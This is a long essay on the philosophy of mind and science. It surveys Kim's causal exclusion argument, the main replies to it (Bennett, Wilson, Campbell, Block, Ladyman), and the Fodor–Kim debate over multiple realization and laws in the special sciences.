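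Kim had another answer for people who identify each pain with a neural event. He said we should ask which of the event's properties is responsible for its effect. When a dictionary falls on a vase, the vase breaks because of the book's weight, not its definitions, although the book has both. Similarly, the pain might be a neural event and cause the wince only because of its neural properties. Kim never worked this version out in full, but it shows that identifying pains with neural events is not enough to make the mental property causally relevant.

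### What each position gives up

If the premises together conflict with the belief that pain makes people wince, then either a premise or that belief must be rejected. Wilson classifies the main positions in the philosophy of mind by which of these claims they reject. The table follows her classification and differs only in its wording for nonreductive physicalists. It lists them as rejecting the exclusion principle, while she says they accept a harmless kind of overdetermination.

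| Position | What it gives up | The price |
|---|---|---|
| Substance dualism | Pains depend on physical states | It is hard to explain why an anaesthetic removes pain |
| Eliminativism | Pains are real | Nobody has ever been in pain |
| Epiphenomenalism | Pains have effects | Pain never makes anyone wince |
| Reductive physicalism | Distinctness | Humans and octopuses may have no single property of pain in common |
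| Strong emergentism | Causal closure | Some bodily movements have no sufficient physical cause |
| Nonreductive physicalism | The exclusion principle | Someone must explain why two distinct causes do not compete |

Wilson argues that only strong emergentists and nonreductive physicalists can hold that higher-level features depend on physical ones, differ from them and have effects. Onnis (2023), in *Questioning, Rather Than Solving, the Problem of Higher-Level Causation*, suggests there may be another strategy.

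A strong emergentist holds that the pain has at least one causal power that its neural base lacks. Kim described denying closure as a relapse into Descartes's dualism, in which a mind moves the body. Denying closure may not be enough. In the first of the two versions of his 2005 argument, Kim reasoned that if the neural process guarantees the pain, and the pain causes the contraction, then the neural process also qualifies as a cause of the contraction. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri show that this version does not depend on closure. So a strong emergentist who thinks that the neural process guarantees the pain must also deny that whatever guarantees a cause is itself a cause, at least in the full sense.

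### Kim's own way out

Kim gave up distinctness for most mental properties. His method, functional reduction, starts by defining a property by its causal role, as functionalists define pain. Scientists then find out what fills the role and develop a theory of how it does so. For pain, philosophers usually call this process "C-fibre firing", after a type of nerve fibre that carries pain signals, though the real process also involves much of the brain. Kim concluded that each instance of the property is identical to whatever fills the role on that occasion. This person's pain is then this neural process, and it causes the wince because the neural process does. Since they are a single cause, the exclusion principle doesn't rule out the pain.

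Unlike Nagel's model of reduction, the method does not need a bridge principle linking pain to the same physical property in every creature. If a different process fills the role of pain in octopuses, then that process is an octopus's pain. The drawback is that "pain" no longer stands for a property that all creatures in pain share. Kevin Morris explains in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, a memorial volume for Kim edited by Horgan and McLaughlin (2022), that functional words apply to many physical states, but on this view there is no further functional property for them to name.

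This drawback may be smaller than it looks. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler (2025) questions how often the same mental ability is realized in different ways. Researchers who study vision in macaques and cats assume that human vision uses many of the same mechanisms, and their success supports the assumption. People even share some basic mechanisms of learning with the sea slug *Aplysia*. Kistler defends a form of reductionist materialism, but he thinks a higher-level phenomenon can be real even when it has a successful reductive explanation. On this point he agrees with Kim, who saw reduction as a way to keep pain as a cause.

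Functional reduction leaves out qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurting of a pain or the look of red. Kim held that nobody can define these by their causes and effects. Closer to Truth quotes him as saying that "if functional reduction doesn't work for qualia, nothing will". He thought functional reduction could still capture the similarities and differences between qualia, because they show up in behaviour. Someone picking ripe tomatoes needs red to look different from green, but could pick them just as well if each colour looked some other way, provided the difference remained. Kim concluded that cognition depends on these relations, so qualia keep some of their causal efficacy. This is why he called his position physicalism "or something near enough".

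The exception is awkward for the example of pain, since most people think they wince because the burn hurts. On Kim's final view, the state that fills the role of pain causes the wince, and the difference between hurting and not hurting may affect behaviour, but the intrinsic quality of the hurt has no effects. Kim had argued against nonreductive physicalists that their view leaves the mind without effects, but he came to accept that this one part of the mind has none. Prices and droughts seem to avoid this difficulty because they have no felt quality.

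### Two causes that are not independent

Nonreductive physicalists usually attack the exclusion principle. The philosophers Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane give a simple counterexample. When a hammer resting on soft clay makes a dent, both the head and the whole hammer cause it. The head is not the whole hammer, yet the two are not like two marksmen who each fire a fatal shot at the same person. So an effect can have two distinct causes without being overdetermined in the usual sense, and Kim was wrong to call the exclusion principle "virtually an analytic truth".

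A counterexample does not explain why pain and its neural base are more like the hammer than like the marksmen. Karen Bennett offered an explanation in *Why the exclusion problem seems intractable* (2003) and defended it further in *Exclusion Again* (2007). Her test is that two causes overdetermine an effect only if each would still have brought it about without the other. Two fatal bullets pass this test because the victim would have died from either one. Two people pushing a car fail it if neither could move the car alone, because both conditionals are then false. One event under two names also fails because it cannot occur without itself, which makes the conditionals vacuous, meaning that their "if" clauses describe something impossible.

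Philosophers have looked for exceptions to the test. Bennett discusses an apparent one in which Suzy fires and Billy, who does not want to be the only killer, aims at the victim only after seeing her shoot. The bullets arrive together, so this looks like overdetermination. But if Billy had fired and Suzy had not, the victim would have lived, because Billy would have fired into the air. Bennett replies that the relevant cause is Billy's firing at the victim. If he had done that alone, the victim would have died, so the case passes the test.

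Whether the conditional "if the neural process had occurred without the pain, the person would still have winced" is vacuous or false depends on how much the neural process includes. If it includes everything physical that the pain depends on, such as the wiring of the rest of the brain, a physicalist thinks the process could not occur without the pain, so the conditional is vacuous. If it includes only the firing of certain fibres, the process could occur without pain, for instance in a laboratory dish. But fibres in a dish do not make anyone wince, so the conditional is false. On either reading, the wince fails the test and is not overdetermined.

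The second reading works only if the firing causes the effect under the same conditions in which it amounts to pain, and those conditions do not always coincide. For example, a spinal reflex can pull a foot back from a hot surface even when a spinal injury prevents any signal from reaching the brain. Bennett could reply that pain does not cause that reflex, so the reflex poses no exclusion problem. Her first reading is unaffected either way.

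A property dualist, who thinks that pain is a nonphysical property tied to the brain by an extra law of nature, cannot use this reply. For the dualist, the smallest change that removes the pain is a breach of that law alone. Nothing physical would differ, so given closure the person would still wince. The conditional that the person would have winced without the pain is therefore true and not vacuous, and the wince may be overdetermined. Bennett would like to conclude that the exclusion argument is a good argument for physicalism but not for reductive physicalism. She claims only that physicalists can use her reply and dualists cannot, because she has not shown that dualists must accept closure. *Explaining Causal Closure*, however, claims that reductive physicalists must give up using the exclusion argument against dualism because of how they have to explain closure.

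Bennett admits that, on her reply, pain has no causal efficacy independent of the physical, but she thinks every physicalist has to accept this anyway. She argues only that Kim has not shown that pains don't cause winces, and does not claim to have shown that they do. *Overdetermination, Causal Exclusion, and the Insufficiency of Mental Causation* (2024) objects that she still assumes too much, because she treats the mental cause as sufficient for its physical effect. It proposes instead that the mental cause is necessary but not sufficient, so that without the pain there would have been no wince. This avoids two sufficient causes, but Kim's principle, as stated above, excludes any second cause, sufficient or not.

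Kim agreed that the wince is not a textbook case of overdetermination, because the pain supervenes on its neural base and so is not independent of it. Bennett thinks this dependence removes the competition between the two causes, but Kim thought it created the problem. He also had an answer to the claim that the neural process could not possibly occur without the pain. In 2005 he wrote that anyone who thinks supervenience holds with that kind of necessity is essentially a reductionist already. If Kim is right, Bennett has defended a position he did not want to attack. She partly agrees, since she suspects that the distinction between reductive and nonreductive physicalism is not very deep.

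Someone might instead accept that pains and neural processes overdetermine winces all the time. Kertész argues that only emergentists who give up causal closure can take this view, so physicalists cannot.

### An argument from simplicity

Morris defends Kim better than Kim defended himself. He concedes the hammer example and Bennett's test, and agrees that a wince could coherently have two closely related causes. He objects to the pattern across all pains. Each marksman's shot has effects that the other shot lacks, such as its own noise, so neither is superfluous in general. But on the nonreductive view, no pain has ever had an effect that lacked a sufficient physical cause. Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not posit more than we need, then counts against pains as separate causes.

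This argument is more modest than Kim's, because simplicity is a reason to prefer one theory to another, not a proof. It also depends on which entities count when the razor is applied. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has argued that only fundamental entities should count, just as a chef who buys flour and eggs does not pay again for the cake. Nonreductive physicalists can likewise say that pains do not count as additions to the neural processes. Also, no one posited pain to explain wincing, since people already know that they have pains. Morris could reply that knowing pains exist is not the same as knowing they are distinct from neural processes, and that the razor applies to the claim that they are distinct. Morris himself claims only that the debate should take place on this ground.

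### Sharing the same powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Wilson explain the lack of competition differently. Wilson's condition is that, on a given occasion, the higher-level feature has some but not all of the causal powers of its physical base. The neural process can make the person wince and can produce a particular trace on an electrode. The pain has only the first of these powers, because a differently realized pain would have left a different trace. The power that the pain exercises in causing the wince is one of the neural process's own powers. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, compares this to a race won by Inez García-Johnson, in which the García family and the Johnson family both have a winner although only one person came first.

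The pain adds no power of its own, so the view is consistent with causal closure. Wilson thinks the pain can still make a distinctive contribution by having fewer powers than its physical realizer. If a person's thirst had been physically realized in another way, they would still have reached for the drink. The thirst's smaller set of powers matches what makes the difference to the reaching.

Kim's defenders can ask why the pain is not then just a physical property with fewer powers. Being red has some of the powers of being red and round, but no one would call redness a higher-level property for that reason. Wilson mentions the philosopher Umut Baysan's reply that a higher-level property must depend on its base as well as share its powers, and redness does not depend on the combination of redness and roundness. This rules out the simplest kind of reduction. Others remain, such as identifying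 pain with "having one or another of these neural properties", and Wilson answers those separately.

Bennett argues that Wilson's account avoids overdetermination only if the pain's power to cause the wince is literally the same individual power as the neural process's. Having fewer powers is not enough, because a rock has fewer powers than a phone of the same size, and someone who throws both at a window can overdetermine its breaking. Having exactly similar powers is not enough either, because two matching rocks can also overdetermine the breaking. So powers must be things that we can count and track individually. Bennett does not say that this view of powers is false, only that it is a substantial commitment and that Wilson presents her account as if it required none.

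In her 2024 restatement, Wilson insists that her appeal to powers assumes almost nothing. By a power she means what a feature contributes to the effects of the thing that has it. A magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic and falls because it has mass, and anyone can accept this without a theory of what powers are. She is equally neutral about when two powers are identical. The magnet example shows that we can distinguish the contributions of two features, but the reply needs a reason to say that pain and its base make one contribution rather than two matching ones. The most readily available reason is that pain is nothing over and above its base, which is close to the dependence that Bennett's less demanding test already relies on.

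### Producing an effect and mattering to it

The remaining reply restricts the exclusion principle to causation as production. On this view, a cause generates its effect, typically by passing on energy or momentum, as in the account that Abbott borrows from Dowe. A dependence view requires only that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Kim acknowledged in 2002 that he had production in mind. The exclusion principle is more plausible for production, since if the neural process has already supplied all the energy for a wince, the pain has none to add. But the wince can still depend on the pain. Kim sometimes granted that effects depend on mental events in this way, but he denied that this made mental events producers of anything.

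Bennett warns that changing the theory of causation does not by itself solve the problem. People who favour the dependence view also believe that two marksmen can overdetermine a death, so they still have to explain why the pain and the neural process are not like the marksmen. Because their theory allows both kinds of case, they need information about how the two causes are related to tell the cases apart. Some defenders of difference-making, such as Marras and Yli-Vakkuri in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*, go further and argue that the exclusion principle is false on their account.

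Relying on production creates problems for Kim. An absence has no energy to pass on, so on this view a lack of rain cannot kill wheat. The wince is also hard to explain. The energy for a muscle to contract comes from fuel already stored in the muscle, not from the motor nerve. The nerve's signal releases calcium inside the muscle, and the calcium shifts a protein that had been stopping the muscle's filaments from gripping one another. Schaffer has used this mechanism to argue that causes often work by removing an obstacle. If he is right, the neural process does not produce the wince any more than the pain does. Kim could reply that the whole physical state of the nerves, muscle and fuel produces the contraction. But this state includes much more than the realizer of the pain, and the realizer was supposed to be the cause that left no causal work for the pain. The philosopher Barry Loewer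 doubts that fundamental physics involves production at all.

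## Does Kim's argument spread to every science above fundamental physics?

Kim wrote mainly about pain and other mental states, but little in his premises is specific to minds. Genes, tectonic plates and prices also depend on physical states, and any physical effect they produce also has a sufficient physical cause. If this means that pain causes nothing, it seems to mean that genes and prices cause nothing either. Many critics, including Fodor, have raised this objection. Some, such as Lynne Rudder Baker and Tyler Burge, concluded that Kim's argument must contain a mistake, since biologists obviously find causes.

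Kim thought this response was too quick. He accepted that earthquakes topple buildings, but wanted to know how they can if his premises are true. Someone who keeps all the premises cannot answer that by pointing out that earthquakes do topple buildings. Not everyone rejects the general conclusion, either. Ladyman (2008) reports in *Structural Realism and the Relationship between the Special Sciences and Physics* that Merricks used the generalised argument in 2001 to conclude that there are no large-scale objects except people.

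Kim needed a reason why his argument does not extend to neural processes. He preserved pain's causal power by identifying pain with a neural process, which works only if neural processes have effects. Baltimore (2013), in *Type Physicalism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that a generalised argument would deprive neural processes of their effects too, and that only the properties of fundamental particles would clearly keep theirs. A physicalist cannot identify pain with one of those properties, because a world with pain among its basic properties would not be fundamentally physical.

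### From pains to earthquakes

Thomas Bontly argued in *Philosophical Studies* in 2002 that Kim's argument generalises. Baltimore restates Bontly's reasoning in steps that parallel Kim's, and we can apply those steps to a fault in the Earth's crust that slips and cracks a dam.

1. Suppose the slip causes the crack.
2. The crack depends on a lower-level state, in which certain atoms in the concrete have moved apart.
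3. Once those atoms have moved apart, there is a crack, whatever happened earlier. So the slip can cause the crack only by moving the atoms.
4. The slip also depends on a lower-level state, the motion of the atoms in the rock. That motion guarantees the slip, so it has as good a claim as the slip to be what moved the atoms in the concrete.
5. The slip is not identical to that motion.
6. By the exclusion principle, and because this is not a case of overdetermination, the atoms in the rock move the atoms in the concrete and the slip does not.

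The argument needs only what Baltimore calls inter-level dependence, which means that whenever something has a higher-level property, simultaneous lower-level physical properties and relations guarantee it. Most physicalists accept this about faults as readily as about pains. The same reasoning then leads from atoms to the particles inside them.

### Orders and levels

Kim replied in 1998 that his argument concerns the relation between a property and its realizer, not the relation between a whole and its parts. He called the first a difference of order and the second a difference of level.

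A second-order property is the property of having some other property that meets a condition. *Levels, orders and the causal status of mental properties* (Gozzano, 2008) explains this with one of Kim's examples. A red ball has a primary colour because it is red, and red gains no extra power by being a primary colour. In Kim's view, being in pain is second-order too. It belongs to the same person as the neural property that realizes it, so the two are rival causes of the same effects.

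The slipping fault and its atoms are different objects, and Kim insisted that supervenience, as his argument uses it, relates properties of one object. For example, Socrates is good because he is honest and generous, and all three properties belong to him. A whole can also have powers that its parts lack. Kim's example is a table with a mass of ten kilograms, which presses on the floor with a force of 98 newtons. None of its atoms could do that alone. He called properties like having this mass micro-based, meaning that an object has them because it consists entirely of certain parts, with certain properties, in a certain arrangement. Being a water molecule is also micro-based, since it consists in having two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom bonded in a particular way, and no atom in the molecule has that property.

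If this defence works, it protects masses, shapes and perhaps faults in rock, but not functional properties such as being money or being in pain, which are second-order on Kim's account. The argument would then apply to economics and much of biology as well as psychology. The sciences it doesn't reach would mainly be chemistry and geology. Bliss and Fernández (2008), in *Causal Inheritance and Second-Order Properties*, suggest that the question of whether the argument generalises can be read in three ways, and that the answer is yes on some readings and no on others.

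Bontly denies that it matters whether the competing properties belong to one object. Nicotine in a patient's cigarettes and asbestos in the air are rival explanations of a cancer, as a driver's drunkenness and an icy road are of a crash, although each pair involves different things. Baltimore adds that the exclusion principle applies to simultaneous causes and does not require them to be in the same object. This is a good answer to Kim's formal point, but ice and drunkenness can each occur without the other, so the examples do not show that a whole competes with its own parts.

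Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, sorts properties by the sciences that study them rather than by parts and wholes. Socrates's pain supervenes on his neurological properties, which supervene on his brain's biochemical properties, and those supervene on its atomic properties. All of these properties belong to Socrates or his brain, so the exclusion argument could apply at every step without moving to a smaller object. Kim admitted that his distinction left this problem unsolved.

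Gozzano sees a problem with the distinction itself. Firing is a property of the nerve fibres, while pain is a property of the person. If supervenience holds only between properties of the same object, pain does not supervene on the firing, so it could change while the firing stayed the same, even in a normally wired body. Kim could reply that pain supervenes on a property of the person, that of having firing fibres. But whether a person has this property depends on what the fibres do, so the reply brings back dependence between levels, which is all the generalised argument needs. Gozzano advises Kim to identify pain with the neural property, which is first-order.

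Ladyman raises another objection. Kim wrote in 2005 that a baseball shatters a window and the individual particles in the ball do not. Shattering the window means moving particles of glass. If the ball can do this and its particles cannot, then the glass particles move for a reason outside the physics of particles, and causal closure fails.

The objection succeeds only if it compares the ball with all its particles taken together. One atom of the table cannot press on the floor with 98 newtons, but all of them together can, and physics describes their arrangement as well as their masses. Closure would be threatened if the table pressed harder than all its atoms did. Since it presses equally hard, and the floor bears 98 newtons, not 196, the table and the arranged atoms do not make separate contributions. The simplest explanation is that the table is those atoms in that arrangement. Kim similarly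 describes the baseball as a composite structure of particles. Identifying wholes with their arranged parts is a better defence than claiming that wholes have powers their parts lack.

### Campbell's attack on the first stage

Most critics grant Kim that one higher-level event can cause another only by acting on the second event's physical base. Campbell rejects this claim, which is step 3 of the argument about the dam. If he is right, the slip can cause the crack even if only atoms move other atoms.

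Kim modelled the step on Edwards's doctrine of constant creation. Campbell points out that the two competitors in that doctrine, God and the earlier stage of the world, are both causes. The atoms in the concrete constitute the crack rather than cause it. The crack therefore has one cause and one physical base, and the exclusion principle does not apply to such a pair.

Kim also held a broader principle, that an event cannot have two complete and independent explanations. Campbell argues that the two explanations of the crack are not independent, because the slip depends on the motion of atoms in the rock, and that motion separated the atoms in the concrete. Kim's principle therefore permits both explanations. In his 2005 book, Kim considered a still broader principle, that an event cannot have two independent sources, causal or not. It permits both explanations for the same reason, and Kim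 did not use it in his final version of the argument.

This reply is more useful to some sciences than to others. Campbell says nonreductive physicalists cannot use it, because they already believe minds move bodies. An economist could use it, since a theory of how droughts affect prices need not mention atoms. But blocking step 3 does not block every version of the argument. Ladyman describes one that compares the physical state of the whole world at two times. If the earlier state is a complete cause of the later one, and the later one realizes the crack, then the slip seems to cause nothing, even if nobody says it moved any atoms. That version still needs the exclusion principle, but it does not use step 3.

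### If there is no bottom level

If causal powers always belong to the level below, it matters whether there is a lowest level. In the Standard Model of particle physics, electrons and quarks have no parts. But Block cites physicists who doubt that the model describes nature at the most fundamental level, and he thinks it is an open question whether matter divides forever, with new properties at each level. If it does, then on this view of causal powers no level has any, and nothing causes anything.

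Block needs only the premise that physicists have not settled whether matter divides forever, because nobody thinks it is also unsettled whether cancer causes death. He imagines a lawyer who defends a tobacco company and an asbestos manufacturer by arguing that they owe no damages until physicists find a bottom level. A court should reject this defence, and Block concludes that we should also reject the exclusion principle it relies on.

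Endless division would leave the evidence that cancer kills as it is, which makes it different from the wild possibilities that could be raised against any belief. If the world began five seconds ago, with false memories and false records, then cancer has not killed anyone in the past either, but that possibility would undermine all the evidence that cancer kills. Before the atomic theory, educated people who thought that matter divides without end had no difficulty believing that diseases kill.

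Kim replies that causal powers stop draining downward wherever a higher-level property is identical to a configuration of lower-level ones. If being water is the same property as being H₂O, water cannot lose its powers to H₂O. The same would hold if the identities continued downward forever, since one property would have endlessly many descriptions. Holubenko (2024), in *The Causal Exclusion Argument and its Critique in Debates on Reductionism*, defends Kim similarly, treating levels as ways of describing one reality, and objects that Block mistakes them for layers of reality, each with its own causal laws.

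Kim's critics doubt that the identities hold. Bontly noted that identical properties must belong to the same things, and no hydrogen atom is a water molecule. But Kim identified being water with a configuration, which belongs to the whole molecule rather than to each atom. *Kim's toppling house of cards* reports Paul Noordhof's objection that the lower-level base of a micro-based property pre-empts it, just as a neural process is supposed to pre-empt pain. This is a problem only if the property and the configuration are distinct, which Kim denied. McGivern (2008) argues that explanations combining several scales of size or time do not fit Kim's identification of higher-level properties with micro-based ones.

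Block argues that one property can have several compositions. A diamond and a piece of glass are both rigid, although only the diamond's atoms form a regular lattice. While both stay rigid, the same laws of motion govern how they turn. Rigidity therefore cannot be identical to the diamond's configuration. Similarly, a normal brain and its exact mirror image would follow the same neurological laws, even though their molecules would be mirror images and a melatonin pill could affect one brain but not the other.

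Kim's usual answer is to split the property, as he did with human and octopus pain, so that the diamond has one kind of rigidity and the glass has another. Block finds no reason to accept this when a single law covers both, except that it rescues Kim's argument. The split does, however, keep causal powers from draining away in each particular case. If this diamond's rigidity is this configuration of atoms, it keeps its effects no matter what makes glass rigid. But Kim still risks losing the single law that covers both objects.

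### Equations without causes

All these versions assume that fundamental physics involves causes. Bertrand Russell denied this in his 1912 lecture "On the Notion of Cause". He thought that philosophers had read a law of causation into physics because people remember the past and can control only the future. Ladyman cites later support for Russell's view from Michael Redhead, who holds that physical laws state functional relations between quantities, and John Norton, who holds that mature sciences need no causal principles. Nancy Cartwright disagrees, and Ladyman calls the matter at least an open question.

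A thrown ball shows what Russell meant. Suppose it leaves the hand straight up at 20 metres per second, and gravity slows it by 10 metres per second every second. After t seconds, its height in metres is 20t − 5t², and its speed is 20 − 10t. So after one second it is 15 metres up and still rising at 10 metres per second. From that height and speed alone, we can use the same law to calculate that the ball left the hand at 20 metres per second. The law determines each state from the other and does not identify the earlier one as the cause, although nobody would say that the ball's position in the air caused the throw.

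A further difficulty is that a strictly sufficient physical condition for a piece of behaviour has to include much more than the neural process behind it. Suppose a person winces a fifth of a second after a neural process begins. Light travels 60,000 kilometres in that time, so anything within that distance, such as a bullet already in the air, could in principle interfere. The condition that guarantees the wince is therefore the state of a sphere of that radius, which contains the Earth and its communications satellites.

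If the equations of fundamental physics include no causes, then the claim that physical causes produce every effect is doubtful. Causation may belong mainly to higher-level sciences such as medicine and geology. Ladyman thinks the special sciences can have causal processes of their own even if fundamental physics has none. He argues that Kim pictures the world as tiny objects hitting one another ("microbangings") and that contemporary physics does not support this picture. He also notes that Kim's *Mind in a Physical World* has no index entry for "physics". The jibe is fair, but it doesn't show which of Kim's premises is false.

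Don Ross and David Spurrett defended the special sciences on similar grounds in 2004, arguing that Kim relied on too narrow an account of supervenience and misunderstood causality. Macdonald (2005) replies in *Causation, supervenience, and special sciences* that a broader account of supervenience does not help avoid Kim's argument, and that it is hard to see how other notions of causality would help. He seems to be right about supervenience, since the version that compares whole states of the world uses the broadest possible base and the exclusion problem remains. He is less convincing about causality, given the difference between producing an effect and mattering to it.

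Kim insisted on production because he thought people could not be agents unless their minds produced their movements. Russo replies, much as Schaffer does, that the path from the mind to a movement includes the removal of an obstacle, so agency cannot require production at every step.

A reductionist can answer Russell by giving up the word "cause" for physics and saying that the argument needs only nomological sufficiency. One state is nomologically sufficient for another if it guarantees the other given the laws of nature. The state of the sphere guarantees a later state of the person's face that constitutes a wince. If the laws are probabilistic, the state of the sphere fixes the chance of a wince. On this reply, the pain adds nothing in either case to what determines the wince or its chance.

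This answer preserves something like causal closure, but it needs a new exclusion principle: if a physical state is nomologically sufficient for an event, nothing distinct from that state causes the event. The ball is a counterexample, because its state one second after the throw, together with the state of everything around it, is sufficient for the throw, yet the thrower still caused the throw. Limiting the principle to earlier states would not help the reductionist, because under deterministic laws a state from a thousand years ago is sufficient for today's wince and would therefore exclude today's neural process as a cause.

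Kim's principle compares only causes that occur at the same time, and the reductionist could adopt that limit too. Then the state of the whole sphere excludes every other cause at that moment, including the neural process, unless the principle makes an exception for parts of the sphere. Kim has grounds for that exception, because in the 1988 paper where he defended his rule about explanations, he listed being part of another cause as one way two causes can fail to be independent. Campbell reports that Kim also listed supervening on another cause, so the same exception would cover the pain.

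## Can a kind with many physical realizations appear in a law?

If the exclusion argument fails, a particular pain or price rise can be a cause, but it doesn't follow that there are laws about pains or prices in general. Fodor (1974) argued in *Special Sciences* that there can be such laws even though every pain and every purchase is a physical event. He was opposing the view that all sciences must eventually reduce to physics. He noted that, oddly, this view implies that the more a special science succeeds, the more it ought to disappear.

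His main example was Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good. It applies when people must accept two kinds of money at the same face value although one is worth more elsewhere. American quarters minted before 1965, for instance, each contained about 0.18 troy ounces of silver. The Mint then switched to copper and nickel. At two dollars an ounce, the silver in an old quarter is worth 36 cents, but a shopkeeper still accepts the coin for only 25. People therefore spend the new coins and hoard or melt the old ones.

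### What a reduction of economics would need

Let S1 stand for an economy in which both kinds of money circulate at one face value, and S2 for an economy in which people stop spending the better kind. On the strict version of Nagel's model that Fodor criticised, reducing Gresham's law to physics takes two further sets of laws:

1. The law of economics: S1x → S2x
2. The bridge laws: S1x ↔ P1x and S2x ↔ P2x
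3. The law of physics: P1x → P2x

Here → means "brings about", and ↔ means that, as a matter of law, each description applies whenever the other does. P1 and P2 are descriptions in the vocabulary of physics. The economic law follows from these laws because an economy that is S1 is also P1, by physical law it then becomes P2, and whatever is P2 is also S2.

Fodor objected to the bridge laws, which on this model have to connect natural kinds. He used "natural kinds" to mean, roughly, the kinds that occur in a science's laws. Many true descriptions do not pick out such a kind. For example, people have moved many objects to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no law of nature applies to those objects as a group.

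Monetary exchange is a kind in economics if Gresham's law is true, but it is hard to see how it could be one in physics. A buyer can hand over a dollar bill, sign a cheque, or pay with wampum, the shell beads that served as money in colonial North America. The laws of physics cover every movement in each of these events, but a physical description that fitted all such exchanges and nothing else would be a long list of unlike items joined by "or". Fodor wrote that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if monetary exchange matched a physical kind. He imagined an immortal "econophysicist" who completes the list at the end of history. Even the complete list would not give a bridge law between economics and physics, because a law must also cover exchanges that could have happened but did not.

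None of this counts against what Fodor called token physicalism, the claim that each exchange is a physical event. (A token is a particular event, such as the signing of one cheque.) Evidence for this claim need not come from finding one neural type for each mental type. The claim would be supported just as well if the neural events that accompany pains varied widely but all had the effects that make something a pain, and neuroscience might explain why they had those effects. Fodor held that the point of reduction is to find the mechanisms by which events come to obey higher-level laws, which scientists can do without matching the vocabulary of one science to that of another.

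He therefore proposed a looser connection between the sciences, in which a higher-level kind corresponds to a list of physical kinds:

Sx ↔ P1x or P2x or … or Pnx

Each item on the list for S1 leads, by its own physical law, to some item on the list for S2. These laws can be combined into the statement that anything on the first list brings about something on the second. Fodor accepted that this statement is true whenever the higher-level law has no exceptions, but he denied that it is a law. For example, it is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and a law that friction causes heat, but he did not think it a further law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat.

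This arrangement also explains how the laws of a special science can have exceptions when the laws of physics have none. Suppose it is a law of psychology that thirsty people reach for water. One of the many physical states that amount to being thirsty might include damage from a stroke, and no physical law leads from that state to any movement that counts as reaching. The psychological law then fails although every physical law holds. Psychologists could avoid such failures by treating each physical realization of thirst as a separate kind, but then they could no longer generalize about thirst.

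### Jade and pain

Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1967 that octopuses presumably feel pain, though their brains are very different from ours. He considered identifying pain with the whole list of physical states that realize it, but wrote that this "does not have to be taken seriously". Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, examined the proposal seriously, asking what is wrong with a list of unlike physical states and whether pain has the same fault.

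Kim's answer starts with jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists have examined a million pieces of jade and found every one green. "Jade is green" seems very well confirmed. They then discover that all the pieces were jadeite. They still have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about nephrite, so they should stop regarding "jade is green" as well confirmed. Kim concluded that "jade" is not projectible, meaning that observed samples do not support predictions about unobserved ones in the way a law requires.

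*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block 1996) illustrates the same reasoning with a medical example in which ibuprofen helped all 50,000 recorded patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus", though none has lupus. If their records confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps everyone with lupus, since the first claim implies the second. Without some restriction on categories joined by "or", a researcher could confirm any claim this way.

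Defining a kind with "or" causes trouble only when the things listed are too dissimilar for observations of one to be evidence about another. Every emerald is either African or non-African, and green African emeralds are good evidence that emeralds from elsewhere are green. Kim's explanation is that emeralds are alike in the relevant way wherever they come from, while jadeite and nephrite are not.

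Pain appears to be in the same position as jade. Functionalists define being in pain as having some property that plays a certain causal role. Suppose that only three properties play it: Nh in humans, Nr in reptiles and Nm in Martians. On this definition, being in pain is then just having Nh, Nr or Nm. Kim argued that if this disjunctive property is too varied to appear in a law, so is pain, because they are the same property. His example was the possible law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Experiments might confirm it for humans, but it holds for them because of how human brains work. If Martian brains work differently, the human results give us no reason to expect the same of Martians.

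As Block points out, this puts the antireductionist in a dilemma. If both pain and the list of its physical realizations are kinds, a bridge law can link them, and multiple realizability does not prevent reduction. If neither is a kind, there is no science of pain in general to defend.

### From causal powers to local theories

Kim gave a second argument, which concerns causal powers rather than evidence. It uses two principles. According to the Principle of Causal Individuation of Kinds, science groups things together insofar as they have similar causal powers. According to the Causal Inheritance Principle, if a physical state realizes a mental property on some occasion, that instance of the property has exactly the causal powers of the physical state. The argument then runs as follows:

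1. A human pain has the causal powers of Nh, and a Martian pain has those of Nm.
2. Nh and Nm have different causal powers, which is what it means to call them different physical kinds.
3. Science groups things by their causal powers.
4. So human and Martian pains belong to different scientific kinds, and pain in general is not one.

This leaves a set of local theories, so Kim says that psychology "remains scientific, though perhaps not a science." Each species can have a restricted bridge law, such as "if x is human, then x is in pain exactly when x has Nh". With enough of these laws, neuroscientists could derive human psychology from human neuroscience, and reptile psychology from reptile neuroscience. If one psychological theory happened to be true of humans, reptiles and Martians, it would have three separate reductions.

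One objection is that even two humans may realize pain differently, as may one human before and after a brain injury. Kim replied that neuroscientists evidently find enough similarity within a species to make their research worthwhile. Without that similarity, each person's psychology would still reduce to the workings of that person's brain, but the details would hardly be worth working out. He also denied that he was abolishing pain, since tables exist even though there is no science of tables.

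The Causal Inheritance Principle is the weakest part of the argument. Kim thought that anyone who denied it would have to accept higher-level powers that have no source at the lower level. They would if they thought a pain had more powers than its realizer, but not if, like Wilson, they thought it had fewer. Human and Martian pains could then share the power to make their owners avoid injury, even though their realizers differed in other ways. Hannikainen (2010) also argues that the conditions for inheriting causal powers are stricter than existing versions of the principle imply, but concludes that physicalism may lead to epiphenomenalism unless multiple realizability is false.

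However, Wilson's view only allows for shared powers. It does not explain why such different states should have any important powers in common.

### Is pain really like jade?

Fodor (1997), in a second paper called *Special Sciences*, replied that jade and pain differ. According to Block's account, Fodor held that only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, so glass treated to look and feel like jade would still be glass. The list of pain's realizers is open, because being in pain is being in a state of a certain sort, whatever it is made of. Even if no silicon creature has ever felt pain, one could, and its state would then be a new realizer.

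Block thinks this distinction helps Kim. A researcher who has examined some of the items on a list has even less reason to generalise to the others if nobody knows what they are. This is right if all we know about pains is that they are on the list. It is less clear if items must meet a demanding condition to be on the list, because meeting that condition may give them other features in common.

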